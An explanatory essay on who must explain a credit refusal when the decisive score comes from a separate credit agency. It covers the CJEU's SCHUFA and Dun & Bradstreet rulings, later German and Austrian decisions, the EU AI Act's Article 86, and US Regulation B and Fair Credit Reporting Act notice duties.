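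## What must a deployer explain when the decisive score came from another company?

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with a credit score of 583. If the applicant asks why, the lender can point to its published rule that it refuses anyone with a score below 600. But it can't explain why the score was 583, because the credit agency calculated it from a file and a set of weights that the lender has never seen.

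In the European Union, the main law on such refusals is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Whoever makes such a decision must also give the person, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved". When one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan, it isn't obvious which of them made the decision.

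### When is a score itself a decision?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

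If calculating the score had not counted as a decision, nobody would have had to explain it. SCHUFA would have had no duty to do so, and the lender, as the CJEU noted, generally doesn't have the information. The court therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application because of a low score.

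The lender's rule meets this test, since a score below 600 always leads to a refusal. Because the rule is readable, the applicant can use it to prove how much the decision depends on the score. If the lender used a neural network with 200 inputs, the applicant would need refusal statistics or access to the network to prove the same thing.

The lender still has its own duties. If no person reviews the refusal, it is an automated decision too, so the lender needs one of the three exceptions and has to explain its rule. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer, reads the judgment as placing the duties on both the credit agency and the lender.

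A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, questions whether a score is naturally a "decision" and points out that the judgment's conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding about banks. The same score could therefore be a decision for one lender and not for another. Suppose a second lender sends everyone below 600 to a loan officer, who approves 40% of them. The judgment doesn't state whether that lender still draws "strongly" on the score, and the agency may not know how each lender uses it.

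The CJEU also left open whether German law validly authorises this kind of scoring. The German court had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation. Without a valid exception, explaining the score wouldn't make it lawful.

### What does the explanation have to contain?

The next case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

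An Austrian court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose to the woman it had scored. The expert's answer included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding 12 months.

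The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this, but complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. For a credit profile, a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

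The lender's one-line rule is easily enough to explain the lender's own step. Publishing the 500 trees of an XGBoost model would not count as an explanation, even though it would disclose the whole model.

Post-hoc explanations are harder to judge. The words "actually applied" effectively require faithfulness, so a surrogate that relies on different features from the model should fail, and SHAP values that credit an input the model never uses could fail too. A counterfactual is safer because the agency can check it against the real model. The ruling does not establish that a counterfactual is always enough, and leaves that question to national courts.

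When two companies are involved, even a correct counterfactual may be incomplete. Suppose an applicant's score would rise from 583 to 604 if they had one fewer credit card. The agency can calculate the new score but may not know that this lender's cut-off is 600, while the lender knows the cut-off but not the effect of the card. Neither judgment states who must combine the two facts. The applicant can do it because the lender publishes its rule.

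The ruling also settled much of a dispute among legal scholars. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision, since the phrase appears only in its non-binding preamble. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people exercise their rights. The CJEU came much closer to Selbst and Powles's view, reasoning that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding why it was made.

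### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

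This makes a secret score auditable in principle, because an authorised outsider can compare the explanation with the real calculation. How much the applicant learns depends on the outcome of each case. If an authority inspects the weights in private and releases only the main factors, the applicant has to trust the authority's check.

The lender gains nothing from this procedure, because the right belongs to the person whose data the agency used. To learn what the score measures, the lender has to negotiate for that information in its contract.

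### What have courts required since?

Several later decisions require more detail than a counterfactual provides. LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, held that an agency must explain which inputs affected a score, how they affected it, and how much weight each had. It rejected the agency's claim to secrecy and held that a lack of transparency can justify compensation if it leaves someone feeling powerless.

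The SCHUFA case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court found that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind a score of 85.96%, and required the data protection authority to enforce a proper disclosure. That score could easily look good to someone who doesn't know the scale.

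noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, published a decision in a dispute about an energy contract. The decision orders one company, apparently the credit agency, to disclose within four weeks the data and statistical principles it used and how important each input was. It rejects a request to stop the other company from automating decisions about energy contracts.

The threshold from the SCHUFA case still matters. The VwGH (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, confirmed in June that the right to an explanation exists only if there is an automated decision under Article 22. It accepts that a score counts as one if it plays a decisive part in another company's decision. At least one claim failed in 2025 because a German court found no automated decision, so an applicant may first have to prove how the lender used the score.

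SCHUFA has moved towards a readable model. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a new score that consumers can calculate themselves. It awards points for 12 criteria, according to the German consumer finance site Biallo (2026). If the lender bought this score, the applicant could trace a refusal back to the data in SCHUFA's file.

But many companies still use older scores. SCHUFA reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of its former industry-score customers use the new one, and it expects about 50% to do so by the end of 2026. Someone may therefore calculate a good new score at home and be refused because of an old one, much as the Austrian customer received a favourable score that didn't match the assessment used against her. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, so even a rare mismatch could affect many of them. *Der neue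 SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German consumer federation vzbv, examines complaints about the new score's transparency.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, with some exceptions. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it under their own authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules.

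The duties below follow the Act as adopted in 2024, with the dates as amended.

| Duty for high-risk credit systems | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it records events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output (Article 13) | Provider | Starts 2 December 2027 |
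| Keep logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them (Article 26) | Deployer | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployer | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is unclear |

The last row is uncertain because *Article 86* covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't yet apply. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended dates, shows no separate postponement for the Article 86 right. The most natural reading is that the right covers no decisions until December 2027, but that isn't settled.

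Two national courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Bulgarian court asks whether a mobile phone customer may learn how a company generated automated invoices. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, reported in May that both cases were pending and argued that neither could yet succeed under Article 86.

Under the amending regulation, the Act covers operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A credit score that has been on sale since 2025 could therefore stay outside the Act for years if the agency does not significantly change its design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

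Once Article 86 takes effect, the deployer will have to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The lender seems to satisfy this if it uses its readable rule to explain that it refused the applicant solely because the score was below 600. Article 86 doesn't clearly require the lender to explain why the score was 583. It is also uncertain whether a lender that only buys a score from an agency counts as a deployer, because the agency operates the system.

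According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex, the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The AI Act's right may therefore matter most for the second lender, whose loan officer uses the score but makes the final decision. The GDPR's right may not cover that decision because it isn't solely automated. The GDPR already applies to fully automated refusals, and the AI Act's delay doesn't affect that.

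If people wrote the lender's rule, the rule itself probably isn't AI under the Act, because the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. A similar rule produced by machine learning may be covered, although an applicant couldn't tell the two apart by reading them.

### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require a lender to tell a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or that they can request those reasons. The lender must generally give this notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The duty applies whether a person, a short rule or a neural network made the decision.

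Regulation B does not let a lender explain a denial by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on the lender's scoring system. "Your score was below 600" would very probably fail too, even though it describes the lender's rule accurately. The applicant needs to know what lowered the score, such as late payments to other lenders or high card balances.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender refuses an applicant wholly or partly because of a credit report. The lender must name the agency, explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, and disclose any credit score it used. It must also list the key factors that hurt the score, usually up to four, and tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, the agency itself may have made a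 decision and may have to explain it.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, listing the score's key factors doesn't satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for the refusal. For example, the lender refused customer 4471 for two missed payments despite a score of 640. A short credit history might be the main factor that lowered that score, but it wasn't a reason for the refusal. For the applicant with a score of 583, however, the factors behind the score are the reasons for the refusal, so the lender depends on the agency to identify them correctly.

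Even with a readable scoring system, the choice of reasons involves some discretion. The commentary accepts at least two methods, which compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose the points are:

| | Payment history | Card balances |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 40 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 45 | 50 |

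Compared with all applicants, this person lost 20 points on payment history and 10 on card balances. Compared with applicants who only just passed, they lost 5 points on payment history and 20 on card balances. Both comparisons use the real points, but the first would lead the applicant to work on payment history and the second on card balances. If the score comes from a black box, the agency must also choose a post-hoc method for dividing the score among its inputs.

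The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its algorithm is complex. It also cautioned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if that reason doesn't accurately describe why it refused credit.

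The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page records that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the withdrawal did not question their content or conclusions. The statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons, so a lender still cannot answer "the algorithm decided". But lenders no longer have the bureau's guidance on how far they may rely on methods such as SHAP.

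A post-hoc explanation can satisfy American law if it correctly identifies the principal reasons, but a readable rule that relies on an unexplained score probably can't. The applicant has little means of checking those reasons, because the credit agency doesn't have to disclose its formula or weights. They can dispute a late payment that belongs to someone else, and the agency must investigate, but they have no similar right to dispute how many points a genuine late payment should take off their score.
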